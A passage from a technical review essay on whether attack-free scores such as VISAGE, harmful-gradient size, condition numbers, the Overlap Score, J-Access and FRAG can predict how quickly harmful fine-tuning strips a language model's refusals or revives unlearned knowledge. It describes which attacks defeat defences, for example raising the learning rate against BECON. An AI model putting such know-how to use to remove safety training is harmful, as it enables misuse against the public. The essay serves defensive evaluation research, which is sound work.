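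A ranking of models would therefore have to keep the size of the gradients, which also depends on the length of the answers and the architecture of the model. Comparing two copies of one model removes the difference in architecture. The Llama 3.1 copies with 256 and 10,000 extra safety examples would suit a first test, because both began with an attack success rate of 0% on the same requests but had very different rates after training on the same 100 Alpaca examples. The test would check whether the unscaled two-sided scores of those examples add up to a higher total on the copy that lost more of its safety. It would have to be repeated for other training methods, since LoRA reversed the order of the corresponding Qwen copies.

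## What can gradients and curvature reveal about fragility?

A training example's score depends on both the data and the model. To compare models, researchers have also studied the neighbourhood of the released weights. They measure how far the weights can move before refusals fail, or how steep and curved the loss on harmful answers is. Most of these measurements involve no harmful training, though many need harmful requests and some also need compliant answers.

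### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, pushed the weights of chat models in random directions and tested the models' refusals along the way. Refusals survived small pushes and then collapsed almost all at once, whereas general abilities declined gradually. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a *safety basin* and summarise it with a score called VISAGE. If $S(\alpha)$ is the attack success rate, in per cent, after a push of size $\alpha$, then

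$$\mathrm{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,[\,100 - S(\alpha)\,], \qquad -0.5 \le \alpha \le 0.5, \quad S(\alpha) < 100.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the push changes each layer's weights by half their length. The experimenters averaged the score over three random directions, with 20 steps along each and 80 harmful requests at every step. This requires about 4,800 replies, but no gradients or harmful answers.

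They applied VISAGE to four chat models that all refused nearly everything, then fine-tuned two of them on harmful examples:

| Model | Attack success before | VISAGE | After 10 harmful examples | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.38% | 90.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.19% | 85.3 | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.0 | not tested | not tested |
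| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 73.3 or 77.4 | 89.2% | 96.7% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. But a score with no predictive value would order a single pair of models correctly half the time, and the attack success rate before fine-tuning gave the same order. The two models also ended only 4 points apart after fine-tuning on 10 examples and 1.3 points apart after 100. The two scores for Vicuna come from different tables in the paper, so the measurement seems to vary by a few points.

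VISAGE also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, which anyone who downloads a model can choose. An earlier version of Mistral, its weights unchanged, scored 74.1 with its default prompt, 20.8 with no system prompt and 85.7 with Llama 2's prompt.

As written, the formula also leaves out every point at which the model complies with all requests. A model that refuses everything up to a push of 0.1 and nothing beyond it would therefore score 100, the same as one that refuses everything up to 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as the average depth of the basin and suggest a measure of width as future work, but width matters more for how much training a model can withstand. And because each push is proportional to the size of the weights it changes, VISAGE can give the same score to two copies of a model that learn at different speeds, if they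 differ only by a rescaling of the weights that leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

### Directions that random sampling misses

Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with the worst one they could find. For Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight leaves the refusal score unchanged in over 90% of random directions. Testing only 44 random directions without a failure is enough to support this claim.

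The researchers then searched for the direction in weight space that did the most damage. In all three models they examined, refusals and general abilities had already collapsed at the shortest distance plotted. Ten steps of harmful fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5-7B in a direction that was almost as bad for refusals, although its mathematics, programming and general knowledge held up. The basin was narrower in the direction of one pass over Alpaca than in random directions, but about as wide in the direction of the developer's own further training. A model that is robust to changes in nearly every direction can therefore still be fragile in the few that an attacker's gradient follows.

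Chen and colleagues also prove that a basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including harmful fine-tuning. Suppose the model's average safety score is $p$ when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs every weight, and fine-tuning then changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$. With the same noise added afterwards, the average score is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

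where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. They describe the guarantee as loose, and their own figures show how loose. For Qwen2.5-7B, $\sigma$ is 0.003 and $p$ is at least 0.9. With $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed score falls to 50% once the weights have moved a total distance of 0.0038. The noise itself moves them about 250 on the same scale. A single step of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ can move seven billion weights a distance of about 0.8, roughly 200 times as far as the guarantee reaches. So the theorem is correct but says almost nothing about real fine-tuning.

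The narrow directions are hard to identify in advance. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the *alignment direction*, the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its base model. Moving Llama-2-7B's weights far along this direction preserved its refusals, but a short move along the direction of harmful fine-tuning broke them. The two directions were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006.

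Yang and colleagues infer that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is dangerous, but this is too broad. Nearly every direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost at right angles to any given one, including the random directions that Peng and colleagues found to be safe. Penalising such movement did cut the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning on partly harmful data, from an average of 21.5% to 4.1%, with no loss of task accuracy. But the penalty covers almost all movement, so the benefit may come from keeping the weights close to where they started.

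*LoX* (2025) plots refusals along the directions in which fine-tuning on Alpaca and on mathematics moved the model, and finds that the safety-trained model sits in a narrow valley. This explains a failure well once it has happened, but drawing the plot requires fine-tuning the model first.

### The size of the harmful gradient

Instead of sampling directions, one can ask the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_H$ which way it falls fastest. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent lowers it by about

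$$\eta\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2.$$

Computing the gradient takes a batch of harmful requests with compliant answers and one backward pass through the model. A large gradient means an attack will make rapid progress on its first step.

The most careful test of gradient size as a predictor comes from research on *loss of plasticity*, in which networks that learn many tasks in sequence gradually become worse at learning new ones. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, define a score called *Optimization Readiness*:

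$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\mathcal{L}} \times \frac{\|g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the new task, $g$ is its gradient over all the data, and $\hat g$ is the gradient on one random batch. The first factor compares the size of the gradient with the remaining loss. The second lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the gradients of different batches point in different directions.

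Wang and colleagues prove that if the curvature is at most $\beta$, one step at a suitable learning rate removes, on average, at least a fraction $\mathrm{OR}/4\beta$ of the loss. They also tested the score on saved versions of small networks. It correctly predicted which of two versions would improve more over the next 100 steps 97.7% of the time on a regression task and 89.9% of the time on recognising scrambled digits. The networks had at most three hidden layers of 100 units, and none of the tasks involved language or safety.

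The $\beta$ in the guarantee matters when comparing models, because a gradient's size is hard to interpret without knowing the curvature. In the two-weight model with output $abx$, the first factor of the score is 4 at $(1,1)$ and 200 at $(10, 0.1)$. This exaggerates the difference between the two points for an attacker who can choose the learning rate. Dividing by the curvature $\lambda = a^2 + b^2$ gives 2 at both points.

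### Immunisation by condition number

An attacker can offset uniformly high curvature with a smaller learning rate, but no single rate suits uneven curvature. The *condition number* measures this unevenness as the ratio of the largest singular value of the Hessian $H$ to the smallest:

$$\kappa(H) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

For a bowl-shaped loss with its minimum at $w^*$, gradient descent with a suitable fixed learning rate satisfies

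$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\|w_0 - w^*\|^2.$$

This guarantees that the squared distance to the minimum falls by 99% within 44 steps when $\kappa = 10$ and within 4,603 steps when $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, turned this into a definition of an immunised model. They consider an attacker who freezes most of a network and trains only a linear classifier on the features it produces. If the features are a linear function $\theta$ of the inputs $X$ and the loss is squared error, the Hessian is

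$$H(\theta) = \theta^\top K\,\theta, \qquad K = X^\top X.$$

A model is immunised if using its features instead of the raw inputs makes the condition number much larger for the harmful task but no larger for the ordinary task, without spoiling performance on the ordinary task.

This is possible when the two tasks' data vary in different directions. Suppose $K$ is $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ for the harmful task and $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ for the ordinary one, so both condition numbers start at 4. If the network doubles the first input, the matrices become $\mathrm{diag}(16,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(4,4)$, so the harmful task's condition number rises to 16 and the ordinary one's falls to 1. If both tasks had the same $K$, any change to the features would affect both condition numbers equally, and immunisation would be impossible.

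Zheng and colleagues score a model by its *relative immunisation ratio*, which is the change in the harmful condition number divided by the change in the ordinary one. In the example, the ratio is $4 / 0.25 = 16$. Their training method reached a ratio of 356 on house-price data and an average of 70 on pairs of handwritten digits. For the image classifier ResNet18, with recognising car models as the "harmful" task, the ratio was only 3.5, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. For a vision transformer, the ratio was 34.5 and accuracy rose slightly.

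In these tests, a higher harmful condition number was associated with slower learning of the harmful task. But the attacker trained only the last layer. Retraining the whole network changes the features, which changes the Hessian. With squared error, an attacker could also skip gradient descent and calculate the best classifier directly with linear algebra. Zheng and colleagues did not test any language models.

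### Why uneven curvature is not enough

The inequality for gradient descent sets an upper limit on the remaining distance. When $\kappa$ is large, it guarantees very little progress, but the attack may still succeed quickly. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a large condition number is therefore necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

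The loss $\frac{1}{2}(100u^2 + v^2)$ has a condition number of 100 everywhere, but the speed of gradient descent on it depends on the starting point. The points $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have a loss of 0.5. At $(0.1, 0)$ the gradient has length 10, and one step with a learning rate of 0.01 reaches the minimum. At $(0, 1)$ the gradient has length 1, and removing 99% of the loss takes 230 steps at the same learning rate. Attacks are fast when the gradient points along steep directions, even if the other directions are very flat.

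To show that an attack is slow, one needs a lower limit on the loss that remains. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the minimum loss and $\kappa$ is greater than 2, the bound of Nguyen and colleagues for one step, over most of the usable range of learning rates, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{t+1} - \mathcal{L}^* \ge \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3}(\mathcal{L}_t - \mathcal{L}^*) - c\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2,$$

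where $c$ is at most the learning rate. A large $\kappa$ keeps the first term high, but a large gradient can cancel it. In the example, the bound guarantees that at least 95% of the loss remains after one step from $(0, 1)$, and guarantees nothing from $(0.1, 0)$. The gradient also has to stay small throughout the attack, and a measurement at the released weights covers only the first step. The proof assumes full-batch gradient descent on a loss that curves upwards in every direction, which is not true of language models.

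Nguyen and colleagues built a defence, BECON, that trains for both properties. To make the harmful loss flat around the released weights (a *plateau*), it uses a penalty much like Booster's but gives more weight to the most sensitive examples. The exact condition number of a large model takes too much compute to calculate, so BECON splits a harmful batch into groups and finds each group's average gradient $g_k$. Up to a constant, the largest $\|g_k\|^2$ is a lower limit on an estimate of the greatest curvature, and the smallest is an upper limit on an estimate of the least curvature. Training pushes these two values apart to raise the condition number. Both values are squared gradient sizes, so BECON doesn't measure curvature independently of steepness.

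They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems with 20% harmful data mixed in. The share of harmful replies was 23.9% after ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4% with the plateau alone and 3.7% with both. This supports the correction, since uneven curvature reduced harmful replies only slightly by itself and more when combined with the plateau.

An attacker with only harmful data could still defeat the defence by changing the learning rate. The same released model gave 1.0% harmful replies at a rate of $10^{-5}$, 34.3% at $5\times10^{-5}$ and 54.5% at $10^{-3}$. Its gradient and condition number at release were the same in all three attacks, so neither measure could have distinguished between them. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. Both they and Zheng and colleagues train models to have particular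 curvature, which does not test whether curvature predicts how easily existing models lose their refusals.

### How harmless training can bend towards danger

A small harmful gradient also gives little reassurance about benign fine-tuning, which follows the gradient of another task. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how a task that seems unrelated to safety can still damage it. They measure safety as the average log-probability of the desired responses to a set of prompts. Their main tool is the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each direction in the weights:

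$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the safety data and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$. If the released model already gives exactly the desired responses, a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights reduces safety by about

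$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

Suppose $F$ is $\mathrm{diag}(100, 0.01)$. Moving the first weight by 0.1 costs 0.5, and moving the second by the same amount costs 0.00005.

If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, a random update should almost always miss them. In a model with three billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, about one part in 30 million of the update's squared length would lie along those directions. This is consistent with the wide basins found by random sampling, but not with the damage benign fine-tuning does to safety.

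Springer and colleagues explain the discrepancy with three conditions. *Low-rank sensitivity* means that a few directions contain nearly all the curvature in $F$, and that the curvature is at least $\lambda$ in each of them. *Initial orthogonality* means that the fine-tuning gradient $g$ starts almost at right angles to those directions, so $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$, where $P$ projects onto them and $\varepsilon$ is small. *Curvature coupling* means that the path bends towards them as training proceeds. Over a short training time $t$, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the weights move by

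$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

$\nabla g$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not. Coupling requires $\|P(\nabla g)g\| \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let $u$ be critical to safety and $v$ be irrelevant to it, start both at zero, and fine-tune on the loss

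$$\tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v-1)^2 + c\,uv.$$

At the start the gradient is $(0, -1)$, so the first step changes only $v$. As soon as $v$ is positive, the last term creates a gradient of $cv$ on $u$. Early in training $v$ is about $t$, so $u$ is about $-ct^2/2$. The safety lost is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda u^2$, or about

$$\frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16. The first update was at right angles to $u$, so a developer who checked its direction would have found nothing wrong.

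The general result has the same form. Under the three conditions, the damage early in training is at least a constant times $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$. (The formal version of the coupling condition also weights the bend by the Fisher matrix, in which case $\gamma$ already includes $\lambda$.) The proof assumes smooth losses, training in infinitely small steps, and a released model that is already optimal for safety, though an appendix relaxes the last assumption. The bound holds only once training has lasted long enough for the bend to outweigh the small initial overlap $\varepsilon t$, and only until the neglected terms begin to matter.

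Within that window, damage that follows a fourth-power law starts slowly. If the gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the beginning, the damage would grow with $t^2$, which is much larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The theory explains how a delayed loss of safety can look sudden. Springer and colleagues call the loss inevitable, but that claim depends on $\gamma$ being greater than zero. They did not measure $\gamma$ in a language model because it would take too much computation, and their experiments do not test whether the damage grows with $t^4$.

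They did examine low-rank sensitivity, using 100 safe answers and a random projection that compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues dominated the resulting Fisher matrix, which was partly unavoidable because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. Guo and colleagues also found that the safety Fisher matrix was concentrated in a few directions. It became smaller and flatter after safety training, but benign fine-tuning sharpened it again in late layers. Low curvature at release therefore does not prove that a model's safety behaviour will survive later fine-tuning.

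### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues turned the quadratic formula into a score for a completed fine-tuning run. If $\Delta W$ is the change in a weight matrix, $\mathrm{vec}$ writes it out as a list and $R$ is the random projection, then

$$\mathrm{OS} = \big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\,\big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big).$$

A high score means that training moved the weights in directions that safe answers are sensitive to. Calculating the score requires the 100 safe answers and the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

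They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A language model then rated the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
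| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was high for the openly harmful examples and both kinds of bad advice, and much lower for the first three datasets. It did not clearly separate the gradient-selected Alpaca examples from the harmless data, although the selected examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random examples. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection was too noisy or that Alpaca is too varied. This exception is serious because a careful reader who could notice bad medical advice would still need a measurement to identify the selected Alpaca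 examples. The score also grouped the mathematics problems with the safe data, although they raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42.

With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harmfulness clearly. Springer and colleagues think LoRA may create new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't include, or that predicting its effects requires the curvature terms they couldn't compute. The LoRA results also weaken their claim that fine-tuning always reduces safety, since two harmless datasets left Llama at 1.10, compared with 1.11 before training.

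Springer and colleagues present the Overlap Score as a way to assess risk in advance, from the dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But $\Delta W$ comes from an already fine-tuned model, so the score isn't strictly an attack-free measure. Producing $\Delta W$ from harmful data means carrying out the attack, and if the data is harmless, the user already has the fine-tuned model and could test its refusals directly. Replacing $\Delta W$ with the first gradient would avoid training, but in the cases the theory is meant to explain, that gradient is at right angles to the sensitive directions, so the score would be close to zero.

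The experiments also compare different datasets on the same model, and don't test how models differ on the same dataset. The score quadruples when the weight change doubles in length, so a high score may partly reflect how far training moved the weights. The main results include no comparison between the score and that distance.

### High rank does not mean trainable

Another way to avoid training is to look at how many independent ways a model has of responding to its inputs. One such measure starts from a matrix whose rows are the model's activations for different inputs. If its singular values are $\sigma_i$ and $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, its *effective rank* is

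$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Another uses the *gradient kernel*, also known as the empirical neural tangent kernel:

$$K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j).$$

Each entry describes how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Researchers who study loss of plasticity often take a high rank in either matrix as a sign that a network can still learn. A high rank would then suggest that the model's safety behaviour is easy to retrain away.

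Wang and colleagues prove that a high rank does not guarantee that gradient descent can train a network. For any number of inputs $n \ge 4$, they construct a network with one hidden layer and a regression task on which gradient descent makes no progress at any learning rate, even though the activations have an effective rank of $n-2$ and the gradient kernel also has a high rank. On the same task, a sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights very probably removes almost all the loss in one step. They prove a similar result for binary classification.

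The construction works because rank depends only on the inputs, while learning also depends on the answers. Suppose a network gives distinct activations to 98 of 100 inputs and zero activations to the other two, and its output weights are zero. Its effective rank can be 98. But if the new task is to give those two inputs different outputs, every gradient is zero and the weights never change. The condition number that Zheng and colleagues use has the same limitation, since with squared error the Hessian doesn't depend on the answers either.

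Such a network is artificial, and in practice rank is sometimes informative. These are the shares of pairs that each measure put in the right order in the experiments with small networks, judged by improvement over 100 steps:

| Measure | Regression | Scrambled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization Readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of activations | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| Rank of gradient kernel | 77.9% | not computed |
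| Rank of Hessian | 74.6% | 71.7% |

On the digits, effective rank did nearly as well as the score that uses the answers, but it fell far behind that score on the regression task. A user wouldn't know beforehand which case applied. Low rank doesn't establish durability, because both matrices have rank 1 even in the one-weight model that learns its task in a single step.

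## Can attack-free measures replace test attacks?

Suppose a developer has two behaviour-matched versions of a model and wants to release the one whose safety behaviour is harder to retrain away. The developer can attack both versions or compare them on a score such as J-Access or FRAG, which needs no harmful training. The score can replace the attacks only if it identifies the more resistant version when the models' outputs don't, and if it remains accurate once developers have a reason to game it.

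### Five tests for a measure

A measure that is meant to replace an attack should pass five tests:

1. It predicts recovery among behaviour-matched models.
2. It holds across different attacks and optimisers.
3. It responds correctly to function-preserving rescaling.
4. It still works after a developer has trained a model to score well on it.
5. It needs only what an auditor has.

The first test is the most important, because a score that predicts recovery across a mixed set of models may only reflect differences already visible in their outputs. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing two unlearning methods. They saved a model after every epoch (a full pass over the data) of unlearning, attacked every saved version, and compared versions from the two methods that had nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material. Researchers could use the same design to test a score.

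The second test matters because models may rank differently under different attacks. *REBEL* (2026) found that models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had similar relearning curves over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. But an automated search for prompts that elicit the unlearned material succeeded 60% of the time against the NPO model and 33% against the SimNPO model, a difference that even a perfect forecast of relearning would have missed.

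In the third test, how the score should respond to rescaling depends on the attacker. If the attacker trains the weights as released, rescaling can change the recovery time, so the score should change too. If the attacker can rescale the weights first, every copy has the same fastest recovery time, so the score should stay the same. Anyone reporting a measure therefore has to specify which attacker it applies to.

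The table compares the main measures on these tests. "Untested" means the studies of a measure didn't report the test, or tried only one kind of attack.

| Measure | Matched models | Attacks and optimisers | Rescaling queries and keys | Trained against | Auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-Access | Weak (0.18) | Untested | No change | Fails | Needs original and retain-only models |
| Unlearning Depth Score | Untested | Untested | No change | Untested | Needs original model, and retain-only model for 0–1 scale |
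| Residual knowledge | Untested | Two kinds of attack (0.45 to 0.71) | No change | Untested | Needs original model |
| Fisher shift | Untested | Untested | Changes, direction untested | Untested | Needs original model |
| FRAG | Untested | Untested | Changes, direction untested | Partly passes | Needs original model |
| VISAGE | One pair, ordered correctly | Untested | Can miss it | Untested | Passes |
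| Size of harmful gradient | Untested | Untested | Changes, but can overstate the effect | Fails | Passes, given harmful answers |
| Overlap Score | Untested | Weak with LoRA | Untested | Untested | Needs a fine-tuned copy |

No measure passes all five tests. VISAGE and the size of the harmful gradient need only the released weights and some text, but there is very little evidence that either predicts how fast a language model loses its safety behaviour. Gradient size fails the fourth test because strong attacks still succeed against models that Booster has trained to have a small harmful gradient.

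### Scores and attacks on the same models

A few studies have computed attack-free scores and then attacked the same models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* measures how much unlearning changed the squared gradient of each weight on the forgotten topic. If $\hat F(\theta)$ lists the average squared gradients, $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_u$ the unlearned one, the *Fisher shift* is

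$$\frac{\|\hat F(\theta_0)-\hat F(\theta_u)\|}{\|\hat F(\theta_0)\|}.$$

Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports a rank correlation of 0.65 between this shift and the accuracy that relearning restored. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Among the eight models that had not collapsed, the correlation was 0.68.

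Those eight models were far from behaviour-matched. Three had barely changed, so they had no lost knowledge to recover, and these three alone could account for much of the correlation. Adaptive-RMU, which recovered the most, had also lost the largest share of its accuracy during unlearning (54%), so a tester could have identified it from its outputs. The model with the largest Fisher shift had lost only 9% of its accuracy.

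The same study measured the shift in curvature but does not claim that the shift predicts recovery. The three nearly unchanged models had curvature shifts of 22% to 29%, which is probably noise in the estimate. A tester who uses curvature should therefore first measure this noise by comparing a model with itself on different samples of text.

The evidence for FRAG is better, since it predicted recovery much better than plain weight distance did in the test on 30 models. Six of those models came from FRP, a pruning method that Chen and colleagues built on the same principle as FRAG. Without those six, the correlation with recovery was −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance, so FRAG's advantage doesn't depend on the FRP models.

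A test with random noise shows why distance fails as a measure of durability. Chen and colleagues added noise to a model with 14 billion weights until the weights had moved almost as far as FRP moves them. The model's accuracy on hacking questions hardly changed, from 58% to 56%, and retraining didn't raise it. The noisy model looked about as durable as the FRP model when judged by distance, although it had forgotten almost nothing. FRAG scored the noisy model 0.39 and the FRP model 9.20.

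FRAG is less reliable at detecting damage. As Chen and colleagues raised the share of weights that FRP deletes from 0.5% to 10%, FRAG rose from 1.5 to 2.4 and the forgotten text became harder to extract after an attack. But general ability fell from 0.54 to 0.14, so the most damaged model got the best score. A developer who optimised for FRAG would have gained durability, unlike one who optimised for J-Access, but would have lost most of the model's general ability.

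Song and colleagues report J-Access, the Unlearning Depth Score and the share of facts revived by an attack for eight models. J-Access correctly identifies which model revived more facts in 22 of the 28 possible pairs, and the depth score does so in 24. Much of this success comes from three models that revived almost nothing, which both scores easily separate from the rest. Among the other five, J-Access orders 5 of 10 pairs correctly, no better than guessing, and the depth score orders 7 correctly. The selection of models also favours the depth score, because Song and colleagues chose four of the eight for their very high or very low depth scores and trained two others to lower J-Access.

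In the BERT-Tiny experiment, Rosati and colleagues estimated how much information about the correct answer a simple classifier could extract from each model's last layer. The unlearned models scored 0.115 and a randomly initialised one scored 0.140, so by this measure the unlearned models had slightly less left to recover. Yet they recovered in 252 steps on average, while the random model needed more than 1,000. A retain-only model, which had never been trained on the distinction, took only 75 steps, although it was worse at its ordinary task. This is a problem for scores that treat a retain-only model as the ideal, because a model can match it and still learn the material quickly.

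A new internal score should also do better than output scores that take little compute. Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures, and one output score, Truth Ratio, scored 94.7%, close behind the Unlearning Depth Score's 97.1%. Truth Ratio compares the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers.

### From a correlation to a choice

A correlation doesn't directly tell a developer how often the score will pick the right model. If the scores and recovery are roughly jointly normal, the conversion takes two steps. First turn the rank correlation $\rho_s$ into an ordinary correlation $r$, and then find the probability that a random pair is in the right order:

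$$r = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\rho_s}{6}\right), \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

For $\rho_s = 0.35$, $r$ is 0.364 and the probability is $0.5 + 0.373/\pi$, or about 62%. These are the results for three of the correlations between J-Access and the share of facts revived:

| Models compared | Rank correlation | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Models that passed an output test of forgetting | 0.18 | 56% |
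| All attacked models | 0.35 | 62% |
| Models from the same unlearning method, counting words from answers | 0.71 | 76% |

Guessing gives 50%. To reach 95%, a score would need a rank correlation of about 0.99.

These figures are averages over random pairs, and a large gap between two scores deserves more trust than a small one. If the scores differ by $d$ standard deviations, the probability that they are in the right order is

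$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ as in the noise guarantee for safety basins. With a rank correlation of 0.71, this gives 93% for a gap of two standard deviations but only 65% for a gap of half of one. With 0.18, even a gap of two standard deviations gives only 61%. An old and a new version of the same model will probably have similar scores, so the smaller gaps are the realistic case.

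A 76% chance is useful for deciding which model to attack first. A developer with ten candidates and time to attack three would do better to start with the worst-scoring models than to choose at random. A wrong choice wastes some computing time, and later attacks can correct it.

The same 76% isn't enough to certify a model, because about one pair in four would be in the wrong order and only test attacks would reveal the errors. The calculation also covers only the order of the models, so the better of two may still lose its safety behaviour in 20 steps. The lowest of the three correlations, 0.18, is also the most relevant to behaviour-matched models, because it comes from models whose outputs had already passed a test.

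### Can a short attack predict a long one?

A brief attack is a possible compromise between a score and a full search, but only a success is conclusive.

The two-weight model shows why. When its weights start at $(0.01, 0.01)$, training the output to 1 takes 59 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and the loss falls by less than 1% in the first 20. A model that starts at $(0, 0)$ never learns, but its loss at step 20 is almost the same. A tester who stopped there couldn't tell a 59-step delay from a permanent block.

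Something similar happens with real defences. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues found that Booster protected Qwen3-8B well against the deliberately weak attack. Under the full LoRA attack, every model they defended in this experiment reached a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. The two attacks differ in their data as well as their length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping early.

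Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of the attack. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended almost equally harmful, so their ranking early in the attack had almost no bearing on the outcome. Harmfulness can also rise and then fall during an attack, as it did for the Qwen3 model defended with VAA. A tester should therefore record the highest level of harmfulness as well as the final one.

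The early part of a long run is also a poor substitute for a short attack. Zloczower and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 337 steps. If the rise was linear, the first 100 steps added up to only about 15 steps at the full rate. An attacker planning only 100 steps would raise the rate sooner and get further.

The same difficulty arose with PATCHER, a defence that developers train into a model by simulating attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that protection was weak when the simulated attacks lasted 50 steps and improved rapidly as they grew to 300. Beyond 300 steps the gains shrank, possibly because the real attacker used different data and the simulated and real training paths diverged. If so, making a test attack longer can't make up for choosing the wrong data.

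Zloczower and colleagues point to a useful check from research on adversarial inputs, which is doubling the length of the attack to see whether it does more damage. If it does, the first attack was too short; otherwise, the tester has somewhat better evidence, though still only for that kind of attack. They could use their 21 checkpoints from each of 84 runs to measure how well harmfulness at step 100 or 500 predicts harmfulness at step 3,375, but they do not report that analysis.

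### The case for each side

The argument for test attacks is that they directly measure what the developer cares about, which is how easily the safety behaviour can be retrained away. A successful attack can be interpreted without a theory and can't be dismissed as an artefact of the score. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, as the history of TAR and RepNoise shows, but it at least rules out the attacks that were tried.

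However, test attacks are an imperfect standard. Hossain and colleagues measured how much tampering raised models' scores on StrongREJECT and three other safety tests. The rise on StrongREJECT correlated with the rises on the other tests at 0.71, 0.54 and 0.66. Two testers could therefore run the same attacks, use different safety tests, and disagree about which model became more dangerous. We shouldn't expect an attack-free score to predict the effect of an attack more closely than two measurements of that effect agree.

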